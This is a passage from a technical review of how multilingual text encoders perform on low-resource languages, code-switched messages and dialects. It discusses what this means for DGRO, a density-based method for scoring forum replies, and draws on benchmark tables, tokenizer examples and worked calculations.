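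Translation matching also makes languages look more equal than they are. The next table shows mE5-large-instruct's scores on tests that use translations of the same texts, so it is fair to compare languages.

| Language | Translation matching | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 93.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Amharic | 92.6 | 81.1 | 49.0 |
| Hausa | 91.5 | 77.5 | 44.5 |
| Oromo | 88.5 | 66.3 | 30.5 |
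| Yoruba | 87.9 | 63.0 | 36.0 |

Swahili leads Oromo by 5 points in translation matching but by about 20 in retrieval and clustering. Translation matching is easier because the right sentence only has to rank above about 1,000 others, most of them on other topics. DGRO has to rank replies to the same post, which requires finer distinctions.

### Southeast Asia and newer encoders

SEA-BED covers 10 Southeast Asian languages with 169 datasets, 120 of them written by native speakers. Ponwitayarat and colleagues tested 17 encoders on it. Indonesian and Tetum use the Latin alphabet, while Burmese, Khmer and Lao each have their own script.

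| Encoder | Indonesian | Tetum | Burmese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5-large-instruct | 79.5 | 69.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.7 | 67.4 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 75.6 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 29.8 |
| GritLM-7B | 80.5 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 78.3 | 65.1 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 24.0 |

The five encoders score within 5 points of one another in Indonesian, but the best and worst are 60 points apart in Lao. The number of speakers doesn't explain this difference. Burmese has about 43 million speakers and Tetum has 1.3 million, yet OpenAI's encoder scores twice as high in Tetum. The Tetum score is unreliable, however, because it is based on only four datasets.

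The gap between languages also depends on the type of test. Averaged over all the encoders, classification scores are 7 points lower in Lao than in Indonesian (70.6 against 77.8), while clustering scores are 25 points lower (18.2 against 43.6). The datasets differ between languages, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern suggests that distances between embeddings degrade more than the information a classifier can recover from them.

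SEA-BED offers more evidence that crowding alone doesn't make an encoder bad. The best encoder overall, mE5-large-instruct, gives unrelated sentences in different languages a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.81. A much weaker encoder, multilingual-MiniLM, keeps most unrelated pairs below 0.08, but it also gives some translations a low similarity.

Newer encoders have improved only slightly on these scores. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (June 2026) reports an average of 80.0 on SEA-BED for its large encoder, compared with 78.9 for mE5-large-instruct. The small encoder averages 76.0, and its lead over the nearest rival is largest in languages such as Lao and Khmer. EmbeddingGemma does well in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese but falls behind in Burmese, Khmer and Lao.

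Scores also depend on how the test texts are worded. For *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in 32 datasets, then tested 16 encoders on the results. Scores fell by an average of 8.4 points on the English datasets and about 2 on the multilingual ones. Larger encoders scored higher on the original texts but generally lost about as many points as smaller ones.

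The smaller multilingual drop isn't good evidence of robustness in low-resource languages. Part of the difference comes from English-only encoders, which can't handle translated texts. Without the translations, the drops were 4.6 and 2.7 points. Human raters also checked the quality of the rewriting only for texts originally in English or Spanish, so nobody knows how well the language model paraphrased the African texts in the collection.

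### Training data, translation pairs and tokenizers

The text used to pretrain an encoder, before any training on pairs, seems to matter a great deal. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared mE5-large-instruct, which builds on XLM-R, with two encoders over ten times as large that build on Mistral, a language model trained mostly on English. All three had similarly multilingual data in their later training. GritLM, one of the Mistral-based encoders, scored slightly higher than mE5-large-instruct on the European benchmark (63.0 against 62.2) but 10 points lower on the Indian benchmark (60.2 against 70.2).

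AfriMTEB shows the same pattern. On the full version, mE5-large-instruct averages 61.3, while no open encoder with 7 or 8 billion parameters scores above 52.1. Uemura and colleagues conclude that language coverage matters more than size. Size can still help within one model family, as the two Qwen3 encoders show in Lao.

Training on translation pairs helps most with translation matching, the task it resembles. LaBSE was trained in 109 languages to pick the right translation from a set of candidates. On SEA-BED it scores 86.8 in translation matching, only a point below mE5-large-instruct, but it trails by 23 points in retrieval and 17 in clustering. Developers who add translation pairs may therefore raise a model's score on the task most often used to test low-resource languages while improving its other scores much less.

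Tokenizers can put a language at a disadvantage before the encoder computes anything. If a tokenizer has no pieces for a script, it may fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An Amharic letter takes three bytes, compared with one for an unaccented Latin letter. The table shows how an English tokenizer with no Amharic pieces would split the greeting ሰላም ለሁሉም ("hello, everyone"), and how a multilingual one might.

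| Tokenizer | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B, E1 88 9D, space, E1 88 88, E1 88 81, E1 88 89, E1 88 9D (each pair of characters is one byte) | 22 |
| Multilingual | ሰላም, ለ, ሁሉም | 3 |

The multilingual pieces mean roughly "peace", "to" and "all". The English tokenizer's pieces mean nothing on their own, and two of the three bytes are the same in every letter of the greeting. The encoder has to reassemble words before it can learn what they mean, and it has had little Amharic text to learn from. It would also cut off long messages, since an encoder that reads at most 512 tokens would stop after about 170 Amharic letters. Some English tokenizers lose even more information by replacing every unfamiliar word with the same "unknown" token, so any two messages with the same number of unfamiliar words look identical.

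Ponwitayarat and colleagues conclude that a language's share of a model's vocabulary doesn't strongly predict its scores, and that more training data would help more than extra tokens. Burmese, Khmer and Lao each have 0.03% or less of Qwen3's vocabulary. The smaller and larger Qwen3 encoders use the same tokenizer, but the smaller one scores 29.8 in Lao and the larger one 78.2. Multilingual-MiniLM has the same vocabulary as mE5-large-instruct but scores nearly 40 points lower in Lao.

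Better tokenizers can at least reduce the fragmentation. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026), a survey of Indian language technology, describes an experiment with 17 languages. In it, tokenizers trained on groups of similar languages split words in underrepresented languages into fewer pieces than a tokenizer trained on all the languages together.

### Measuring what languages share

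Building tests for every language is slow, so researchers have looked for a quicker check. If an encoder represents two languages similarly, a skill it learns in one should carry over to the other. Researchers use several measures to try to predict this cross-lingual transfer from the embeddings alone.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities within one language to the pattern within another. Take the same sentences in both languages, and subtract each language's average embedding. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of sentences $i$ and $j$ in the first language, and $L_{ij}$ the dot product of their translations. In its basic form,

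$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It is 1 when the two patterns are identical up to scale. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) combines how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages with how many other languages appear among a language's neighbours. It ranges from 0, for complete separation, to 1.

Suppose four English sentences have the embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and their Hausa translations, in the same order, have $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The Hausa embeddings are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so the similarities within each language are the same and CKA is 1. But each English sentence has the same embedding as the translation of a different sentence, so translation matching would score 0. Counting neighbours from other languages wouldn't reveal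 the problem either, because the two languages' embeddings are thoroughly mixed.

In practice ILO does much better than CKA. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures in September 2026, using the 21 language models and five tasks described earlier. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures whether each number in a sentence's embedding rises and falls with the same number in its translation's embedding. GMM dominance fits a statistical model to the directions with the most variance, then counts the tokens that look more like another language than their own.

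| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | After allowing for model size | Significant within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | Yes |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | No |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | No |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | No |

GMM dominance is misleading because it discards directions with little variance. In models such as Qwen3-8B, those directions show a text's language, so discarding them gives a score of 0.90, which wrongly indicates that the languages are thoroughly shared. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model whose variance is spread over many directions, scores 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. But XGLM transfers much better than OPT, and ILO ranks the two correctly.

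ILO's correlation of 0.90 should be interpreted with some caution. The 21 models come from only five families, and the correlation falls to 0.78 without the OPT models. All ten languages have plenty of training text, and none of the models is an encoder of the kind DGRO uses. Holmström and colleagues say they can't tell whether ILO would remain the best measure for languages that are rare in the training data.

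In a January 2026 study, *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen tested other measures on such languages. They trained three African-language encoders on a task in one language and tested them on the same task in another, running 816 of these experiments across 12 languages. The tasks were finding names in text, labelling parts of speech, and judging the sentiment of tweets. For each pair of languages, they also computed five measures from FLORES sentences, including CKA but not ILO. One was the cosine gap, the average similarity of translated pairs minus the average similarity of all pairs. This gap would be 0 in the quarter-turn example, correctly showing that the translations don't line up.

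The cosine gap's rank correlation with transfer averaged 0.41, and the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was the right translation did about as well, at 0.40. CKA's correlation was only 0.10, so CKA was a poor guide in both studies, which used different models and languages. The difference between 0.90 and 0.41 doesn't mean that ILO is twice as good, because Idris and colleagues had a much harder task. They predicted the result for individual pairs of languages, each from a single training run, whereas Holmström and colleagues ranked whole models by scores averaged over many languages and tasks.

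Idris and colleagues found that a larger cosine gap went with better name-finding transfer within each encoder, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.60, but the correlation reversed to −0.18 when they pooled the three encoders. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap, 0.035, and the worst average score, while Serengeti had a gap of 0.004 and did much better. The cosine gap can therefore help identify which languages a given encoder connects well, but not which encoder to use.

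The cosine gap is an unreliable guide even for choosing a training language. With AfriBERTa, it picked the best one for named-entity recognition half the time, compared with 9% for guessing, and with AfroXLM-R a quarter of the time. Language relatedness, which can be measured without an encoder, predicted transfer nearly as well on average and better with AfroXLM-R.

For tweet sentiment, only 2 of 15 correlations were statistically significant. Idris and colleagues call this inconclusive because they had just 30 language pairs and measured similarity on formal sentences. Forum messages are more like tweets than like FLORES sentences, so a community that checked an encoder on formal translations could easily misjudge how it would handle their own conversations.

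## Code-switched text

Most benchmark texts are in one language and its standard script, but members of bilingual communities often mix languages within a message, and many type their own language in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of WhatsApp messages from patients in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages used Latin letters. Such messages affect both DGRO's search for similar posts and its scoring of replies.

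### What the encoder receives

An encoder receives tokens without language labels. For *MiLQ* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025), bilingual speakers wrote mixed-language versions of existing search queries. One German query contains "Intellektuelle Eigentumsrechte" (intellectual property rights), which the tokenizer splits into pieces that include "Intellekt" (intellect) and "Eigen" (own). The mixed version keeps the German grammar but uses the English phrase, and its English tokens matched a relevant English passage more closely than the German pieces did.

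Writing a language in Latin letters can make its words look like unrelated words in another language. "Hum ghar pe the" is Hindi for "We were at home", and its last word is spelled like the English article. A tokenizer gives both words the same token, and so the same starting vector, and the model can tell them apart only by the surrounding words. Writing the sentence in Devanagari avoids this, but the sentence then shares no word pieces with its Latin-letter version. Latin-letter spelling also varies, so the Hindi word for "how" may appear as "kaise" or "kese". Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that such variation makes it harder to split words into useful pieces.

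A token's vector depends on its neighbours, so changing the language of one word also changes the vectors of the words around it. The embedding of a message half in German and half in English may therefore lie between the embeddings of its two full translations or off to one side. It would lie roughly halfway between them if the encoder simply averaged fixed word vectors.

### Mixed queries and English documents

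*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu et al., April 2026) measured how much mixing languages harms search. The researchers built a benchmark, CSR-L, by rewriting English queries from four existing tests as English mixed with Chinese or Japanese. They left the documents in English. Three of the researchers, all native Chinese speakers who also work in English and Japanese, rewrote the queries, and a second person checked each one.

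The table shows scores for the original queries and then for the English-Chinese ones. The first three tests use nDCG.

| Encoder | Arguments | Computer code | Covid-19 research | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 → 22.9 | 80.7 → 72.9 | 66.6 → 50.4 | 47.2 → 35.3 |
| Multilingual E5 | 49.3 → 42.8 | 81.2 → 74.0 | 71.6 → 56.5 | 49.7 → 42.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 55.0 → 50.0 | 61.3 → 59.3 | 54.7 → 52.3 | 42.0 → 39.7 |
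| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 → 68.6 | 99.2 → 98.9 | 94.7 → 89.7 | 69.9 → 66.2 |

The average understates the loss because it includes the fourth test, on which most encoders score close to zero in any language. That test measures whether a ranking changes correctly when the instructions change. Without it, e5-large-v2 loses 14.5 points instead of 11.9, and multilingual E5 loses 9.6 instead of 6.9.

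The result for e5-large-v2 is directly relevant to DGRO because, of the three encoders Gerard and Volkova tried, e5-large-v2 was the most accurate in all seven English subreddits. An encoder can evidently do well in English communities and still perform poorly on mixed text.

Much of the encoder's loss probably comes from words it can't interpret. One rewritten query is "Should teachers get 终身教职?", where the Chinese means "tenure". An encoder that can't interpret Chinese is left with "Should teachers get", which could be about almost anything. Adding common Chinese words to its vocabulary recovers part of the loss.

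Multilingual encoders are trained on both languages, so their losses need another explanation. Mixing may itself be harmful, or mixed queries may match English documents less well because they contain less English. Results on CSR-L can't distinguish these explanations because it has no fully Chinese queries for comparison. Zeng and colleagues also tested retrieval of Chinese documents, where mixing English into Chinese queries lowered scores by 4.6 to 7.9 points. The loss therefore also occurs with queries that start out in Chinese, but here too the mixed queries matched the documents' language less well than the originals did.

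In MiLQ, a search model trained on single-language data retrieved English documents with an average precision of 9.5 for queries in Swahili or Somali, 36.3 for queries mixing either language with English, and 57.9 for English queries. Adding English greatly improved retrieval, but this model keeps a separate vector for every token, so an English word in the query can match the same word in a document directly. An encoder that compresses the whole message into one vector may gain less.

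Zeng and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the queries. With e5-large-v2, the original and mixed queries formed two separate clusters, while with the smallest Qwen3 encoder they overlapped much more. On the argument queries, the distance between the centres of the two groups was 0.25 for e5-large-v2 and 0.20 for Qwen3. These distances are hard to compare because one encoder may crowd its embeddings more than the other. The separation occurred alongside worse search results, but Zeng and colleagues did not test whether moving the clusters together would improve them.

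### Other tasks, and the reranking scores

Zeng and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting so they could cover more tasks. The resulting benchmark, CS-MTEB, has 11 tasks and mixes English with nine other languages. Two raters rated 50 of the queries for naturalness, with an average score of 9.2 out of 10.

The table gives the English-Chinese results for two encoders. In the similarity task, only one sentence of each pair is mixed.

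| Task | e5-large-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 51.8 → 40.5 | 73.7 → 69.7 |
| Clustering | 62.0 → 55.7 | 68.2 → 61.7 |
| Classification | 74.0 → 57.5 | 72.1 → 68.5 |
| Sentence similarity | 84.6 → 59.4 | 91.1 → 86.7 |

Qwen3's performance drops most on clustering, the task closest to DGRO's. The drop is striking because the language model introduced code-switching into only 10% of the document text.

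The benchmark's headline figure, a drop of up to 27%, includes a reranking task whose scores look suspicious. Qwen3's reranking score falls from 63.1 to between 36.0 and 37.3 whether the other language is Chinese, Japanese, German or Spanish, while its retrieval scores fall by only 4 to 7 points. A drop this uniform across languages suggests that the scoring changed along with the queries, perhaps because the mixed version ranked more candidates. Without this task, the English-Chinese drop is about 21% for e5-large-v2 instead of 27%, and about 6% for Qwen3 instead of 11%.

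CSR-L's reranking figures need care because Zeng and colleagues had the rerankers score every document in the collection. A reranker is a model that reads a query and a document together, and it normally reorders only the best results from a faster search. Jina AI's reranker reached only 22.7 on the original argument queries when it scored every document, compared with 62.0 when it reordered the top 100 results. In that standard setup, mixing languages in the queries lowered its score to 58.2 on arguments and from 89.4 to 84.2 on Covid-19 research, so reading the query and document together doesn't prevent the loss.

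### Blending two embeddings

In June 2026, Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, took another approach and mixed the embeddings instead of the words. They embedded two translations of the same query, $a$ and $b$, and combined them in a fixed ratio:

$$e(\lambda)=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,b}{\|(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,b\|}$$

At $\lambda=0.3$, for example, the second language contributes 30%. The experiments covered 35 language pairs with BGE-M3, using searches over documents in the first language, the second or both.

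The best blend scored higher than the better of the two single-language queries in 88 of the 105 combinations, and the average gain across all 105 was 0.7 nDCG points. Choosing the best ratio after seeing the results exaggerates such gains, but probably not by much here. In a separate test, ratios chosen on one set of queries gained 0.72 points on another, out of a possible 0.76.

Blending helped in every combination without English documents and made almost no difference when English documents were present. For documents in every other language, English was the best language to blend into the query. A half-English blend scored 1.7 points higher than a purely Chinese query on Chinese documents, and the gain for Arabic documents was 2.9 points.

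Zhu and colleagues suggest that encoders represent meaning best in English because they learn from so much English text. A simple model shows how that could produce the pattern. Suppose each embedding has a random error, with a variance of 1.0 for Chinese queries and 0.2 for English ones. If the errors are independent, an equal blend has a variance of $(1.0+0.2)/4=0.3$, which is much lower than for Chinese alone but slightly higher than for English alone. The blend can still outperform a purely English query when the documents are in Chinese, because it partly matches their language.

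The dataset may also exaggerate the importance of English. Its queries and passages in other languages are translations of English originals, so an English query can restore meaning that the translation lost. This would make English a good language to blend in even if the encoder handled every language equally well. A smaller test with five low-resource languages has the same problem because both its queries and its documents were machine-translated. In that test, blending in English raised scores by 4.3 points for Swahili and 7.0 for Amharic.

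A blend of embeddings differs from natural code-switching in an important way. It combines two complete versions of the query, while a mixed message usually expresses each idea only once, in one of the languages. To compare the two, Zhu and colleagues had a language model mix queries word by word. If $m$ is the embedding of a mixed query, its position relative to the two single-language versions is

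$$r=\frac{(m-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\|b-a\|^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{\|(m-a)-r\,(b-a)\|}{\|b-a\|}.$$

Here $r$ runs from 0 at the first version to 1 at the second, and $\delta$ measures how far the query lies from the line between them. With $a=(1,0,0)$ and $b=(0,1,0)$, a mixed query at $(0.6,0.6,0.53)$ has $r=0.5$ and $\delta=0.39$, so it is halfway along but well off the line.

For English and Chinese, the mixed queries stayed close to the line and moved along it steadily as the share of Chinese grew, so mixed text can land between the two languages, at least in BGE-M3. But in each of 12 combinations of query and document languages, a single-language query gave the best search result, and the mixed queries scored 3.4 to 6.1 points below blends in the same ratio. Faulty rewriting explains some of this. One query, "what foods are good if you have gout?", became "如果 you 有 gout?", which means only "If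 you have gout?".

### Natural mixed text

Apart from the Swahili, Somali and Amharic tests, nearly all this evidence comes from languages with plenty of training text, and researchers or language models rewrote most of the queries. Gupta and colleagues add that research on code-switching concentrates on pairs that include English. Very little of the evidence therefore applies to a forum where people mix Hausa with Yoruba.

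Code-switching habits also differ between communities. Kim, Kang and colleagues asked three speakers of each language which version of a short query they preferred. In Somali, the mixed version averaged 2.26 votes out of 3 and the English version 0.01. Somali speakers explained that they often use English for modern concepts. In Swahili, the English version averaged 2.01 votes and the mixed version 0.82. A generator that mixes every language with English in the same way would misrepresent at least one of these groups.

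Sharma and colleagues asked four language models to rewrite 142 English answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, using Latin letters and mixing in some English where that read naturally. They used BGE-M3 to measure how similar each result was to the English original. Qwen3.5-35B's genuine Telugu answers had an average similarity of 0.67. When the model copied the English instead, the similarity was 1.00, as it must be for identical texts. Across all its answers, similarity correlated at about 0.8 with the share of words that matched the English. Answers that broke down into endless repetition still scored between 0.38 and 0.72, so some scored as high as genuine Telugu.

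The similarity scores also did not reflect differences in style. Native speakers rated GPT-5.5's answers at 10.7 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8's at 9.3, mainly because GPT-5.5 sounded more natural and chose a more suitable level of formality, but BGE-M3's average similarities were nearly the same, at 0.790 and 0.786. The ratings are weak evidence because they cover only 72 answers, with one rater per language, but a community's norms govern both naturalness and formality.

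Embeddings of code-switched text don't always separate by script. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) compares Persian-English sentences that differ in whether the English words appear in Latin or Persian script. In a two-dimensional plot of a multilingual encoder's embeddings for 80 pairs, the two versions were thoroughly mixed together. Such a plot can hide differences in the other dimensions, so it is weak evidence about the distances between embeddings.

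Training on mixed text should help, and some models have been trained this way. In *A Two-Way Street*, Mazumder and Anil (2026) review work on HingBERT, an existing model trained further on Hindi-English text, and conclude that this works better than only fine-tuning a multilingual model on labelled examples. Few other language pairs have enough mixed text for this. HingBERT was also trained to predict missing words, so it would need further training for the distances between whole messages to reflect how similar their meanings are.

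Gupta and colleagues describe ConCSE, which trains those distances directly by pulling the embeddings of a sentence and its mixed version together. This could help DGRO recognise a fitting reply however its author mixes languages. It could also erase differences that members care about, if switching to English in their forum sounds formal or distant. Gupta and colleagues report a related problem in search, where training on mixed text can align the languages better but make the encoder worse at judging relevance.

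Synthetic text is the usual substitute where natural text is scarce. Mazumder and Anil cite a study in which adding it improved a model's predictions of mixed text about as much as doubling the natural data. But the quality of synthetic text varies by language pair, and they say no existing metric is reliable enough to filter out bad sentences. Another option is to convert the script first. In sentiment analysis of Arabic written in Latin letters, automatic conversion to Arabic script scored 76%, close to the 78% for conversion by hand.

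Natural code-switched data exists for testing. *BnSentMix* (2024) provides 20,000 Bengali-English messages with sentiment labels, and *RetrieveGPT* (Deroy and Maity, 2024) covers search in Bengali-English Facebook conversations written in Latin letters. Neither records which of two replies a community prefers, which a direct test of DGRO would need.

### Mixed replies in a density score

We can again only infer how DGRO would treat mixed replies. The most likely problem is that accepted mixed replies are rare and lie in a sparse region, so DPO trains the model to stop mixing languages.

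Whether this happens depends on where mixed text is embedded and on what else the community has accepted. Suppose two fitting replies have a cosine similarity of 0.8 if they are both English, both Hausa or both mixed, and 0.5 if one is English and the other Hausa. Mixed replies might be embedded between the two languages, with a similarity of 0.7 to replies in either, or away from both, with a similarity of 0.4. The table shows the densities of an English and a mixed candidate that fit equally well, using the kernel from the density formula with $\sigma^2=0.4$.

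| Accepted replies in the reference set | Mixed text lands between: English, mixed | Mixed text lands to the side: English, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% English, 10% mixed | 0.59, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| 50% English, 50% Hausa | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.22 |
| 10% English, 90% mixed | 0.49, 0.59 | 0.26, 0.57 |

The mixed candidate loses in a mostly English set wherever its embedding falls. In the evenly divided set, it wins if its embedding falls between the two languages, because it is then fairly close to every accepted reply. In that case, DGRO could train a model to mix languages in a forum whose members keep them separate.

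When most accepted replies are mixed, the mixed candidate wins even if mixed text lies far from both languages, because it only has to be close to other mixed replies. This exception fails if the mixed replies differ too much from one another, which could happen because members may switch languages at different points and spell the same word differently. If the similarity among mixed replies fell to 0.65, and their similarity to English replies was also 0.65, the English candidate would win by 0.44 to 0.42 even though 90% of the accepted replies were mixed.

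The search for similar posts could also introduce errors. CSR-L suggests that a post mixing two languages will often retrieve less relevant posts than the same post in English would, so the reference set may be a poor guide even before scoring begins.

This matters only if the model produces mixed candidates, because DGRO ranks only the replies it is given. Language models don't always write in the form a community uses. When Sharma and colleagues asked for Telugu in Latin letters, Qwen3.5-35B returned the English unchanged in 16 of 142 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Telugu script in 24. If every candidate is in plain English, DGRO can neither penalise mixed replies nor teach the model to write them.

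## Dialects and minority varieties within a community

A dialect usually shares its script and most of its words with the standard language, so an encoder should connect the two more easily than two separate languages. In English, dialect texts do get embeddings very close to those of their standard versions. But small differences in distance still decide how DGRO ranks replies to the same post. The English result also may not hold for other languages, because few of their dialects have as much training text.

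### English dialects in an encoder

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) uses the first EmbeddingGemma to compare standard American English with other varieties of English. It draws on two collections of paired texts. One pairs real tweets in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, with versions that people rewrote in standard English. For the other, a program applied grammatical rules to turn standard texts into five varieties, including Appalachian, Indian and Singaporean English. Yang also measured how much misspelling or translating the standard text changed its embedding.

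| Standard English text compared with | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Rule-generated dialect version | above 0.98 |
| The same tweet with about 5% of characters swapped | 0.96 |
| The original tweet in African American English | 0.92 |
| The same tweet with about 15% of characters deleted | 0.84 |
| The same tweet in another language | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| An unrelated text | 0.41 |

The rule-generated figure is probably too favourable, because the program changes some of the grammar but leaves most of the vocabulary alone, while real tweets have their own slang and spelling. The 0.92 is a better guide to forum text.

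Yang then trained a simple classifier to tell African American English from standard English, using the hidden states (the numbers a model's layers compute) of nine language models. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for every model. When Yang fed in the text one character at a time, accuracy fell but never below 86%.

A classifier can easily tell dialect from standard text even when the two versions of a text have very similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures the total size of a difference, but a classifier can detect a small difference if its direction is consistent. Between embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.04, or a distance of 0.2. Suppose that writing in dialect moves every text by 0.2 in the same direction. If the texts otherwise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, their standard deviation along that direction is about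 $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$. The means of the two groups are then 5.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 99.7% of texts correctly.

Nobody has shown that EmbeddingGemma's differences are this consistent. Yang ran the classifier on other models and other texts, mostly mathematics and reasoning problems.

The similarity of matched pairs does limit how strongly an encoder can favour texts in the same variety. Let $m_S$ and $m_D$ be the average embeddings of the standard and dialect versions of the same texts. As with two languages, the same-variety advantage, averaged over both varieties, is half of $\|m_S-m_D\|^2$. The squared distance between two averages can't exceed the average squared distance between the pairs, so for embeddings of length 1

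$$\tfrac12\|m_S-m_D\|^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\text{mean}\,\|x_S-x_D\|^2\;=\;1-\text{mean}\cos(x_S,x_D).$$

In EmbeddingGemma, the limit is 0.02 for the rule-generated texts and 0.08 for the tweets. The advantage reaches the limit only if dialect shifts every text in the same way. The limit applies to the average of the two varieties, so one variety could have a larger advantage than the other.

Even a small shift in representation can affect a model's performance. In the final layers of the language models, the dialect versions stayed closer to the standard originals than almost any misspelled or translated version. Yet on a set of reasoning problems, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 or less for misspelling and translation.

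### Dialects of other languages

The high similarities found in English don't reliably hold in other languages. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) compared how Llama-2-7B, an older language model trained mostly on English, represents matched standard and dialect sentences. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of standard text and tested them on both varieties. The classifiers identified the purpose of a request in German and Italian, and the topic of a sentence in Arabic.

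| Language | Similarity of matched sentences | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.783 | 94.2% | 61.1% |
| Italian | 0.858 | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Arabic | 0.989 | 77.5% | 73.9% |

The German and Italian classifiers lost 33 and 23 points, respectively. Among the German dialects, Swiss German scored lowest, at 53.0%. The classifiers' situation was similar to that of a density score whose accepted replies are nearly all in the standard language.

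The high Arabic similarity is little reassurance because three of the seven test varieties reportedly contain much text that nearly duplicates Modern Standard Arabic. Srivastava and Chiang also don't report the similarity between unrelated Arabic sentences, which could be close to 0.99 too if the model's representations are crowded together.

Spelling seems to account for part of the German gap. After further training on standard text with random misspellings, the German similarity rose to 0.902 and accuracy on the dialects to 71.2%. A multilingual encoder might start from a higher similarity than Llama-2 did, but this comparison can't show that.

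*INDIC DIALECT* (2026) reports the same pattern in India as in English. Dialects such as Kulluvi and Mandyali overlap heavily with standard Hindi in the embedding space of IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, but dialect identification is still highly accurate.

Gaps in task performance between dialects vary widely in size. On a reading test, *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) found that one model lost 2.8 points in Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 in Mesopotamian, though the quality of the translations may explain some of this. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that nearly every model answered more accurately in the more prestigious of two Arabic varieties, usually by a small margin. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found that translations from 20 dialects kept 73% to 86% of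 the score for standard Japanese on BLEU, which counts words shared with a reference translation, and 90% to 96% on a measure designed to capture meaning.

### Searching across dialects

DGRO first has to find similar posts, and dialect spelling makes that harder. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (Litschko, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) presents a search test that uses article titles in standard German as queries for Wikipedia articles in seven dialects and regional languages of Germany. The standard name for Munich is *München*, but a relevant article might call it *Minga*, *Münche* or *Minche*. Native speakers checked place names and other terms, which had an average of 2.5 dialect variants each.

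They tested BM25, which matches words, and two methods built on mBERT. MonoBERT reranks BM25's results, while ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every token and searches the whole collection. The table gives average nDCG scores.

| Method | Trained on standard German | Trained on the dialects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no training) | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| MonoBERT | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| ColBERT | 0.764 | 0.785 |

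BM25 does well partly because many names are spelled the same in dialect and standard German. On a harder set of queries with known dialect variants, BM25 scored 0.390 and ColBERT 0.428. When Litschko and colleagues also counted articles with alternative spellings as correct, the scores fell to 0.353 and 0.411.

Having a language model translate the articles into standard German raised scores by 0.15 to 0.29. The model had probably seen these Wikipedia articles in training, so the gain might be smaller on a private forum. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) instead added dialect spellings to the query, which takes less compute and improved BM25 in all five dialects tested.

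These results leave two gaps for DGRO. DGRO's encoder compresses a text into a single vector, but neither neural method does. Also, every document was in a dialect, so the test couldn't show whether standard German documents would have ranked above relevant dialect ones.

### What a minority share does to the density score

Suppose 135 of the 150 accepted replies in a reference set are in the standard variety and 15 are in dialect. Two candidate replies, one in each variety, fit the post equally well. Each has an average similarity of 0.6 to the accepted replies in its own variety, and its similarity to those in the other variety depends on the encoder.

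| Similarity across varieties | Standard candidate | Dialect candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the dialect candidate scores $(135\times0.5+15\times0.6)/150=0.51$. DGRO averages kernel values instead of raw similarities, but the arithmetic is the same if the numbers are kernel values.

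If $q$ is the share of accepted replies in dialect, $s$ the similarity within a variety and $c$ the similarity across varieties, the standard candidate leads by

$$(1-2q)(s-c).$$

The penalty therefore arises only when one dialect has a smaller share of the reference set and the encoder separates the dialects. If the encoder doesn't separate them, $s-c$ is 0 and there is no penalty. If the reference set is evenly divided, $1-2q$ is 0 and separation doesn't favour either candidate.

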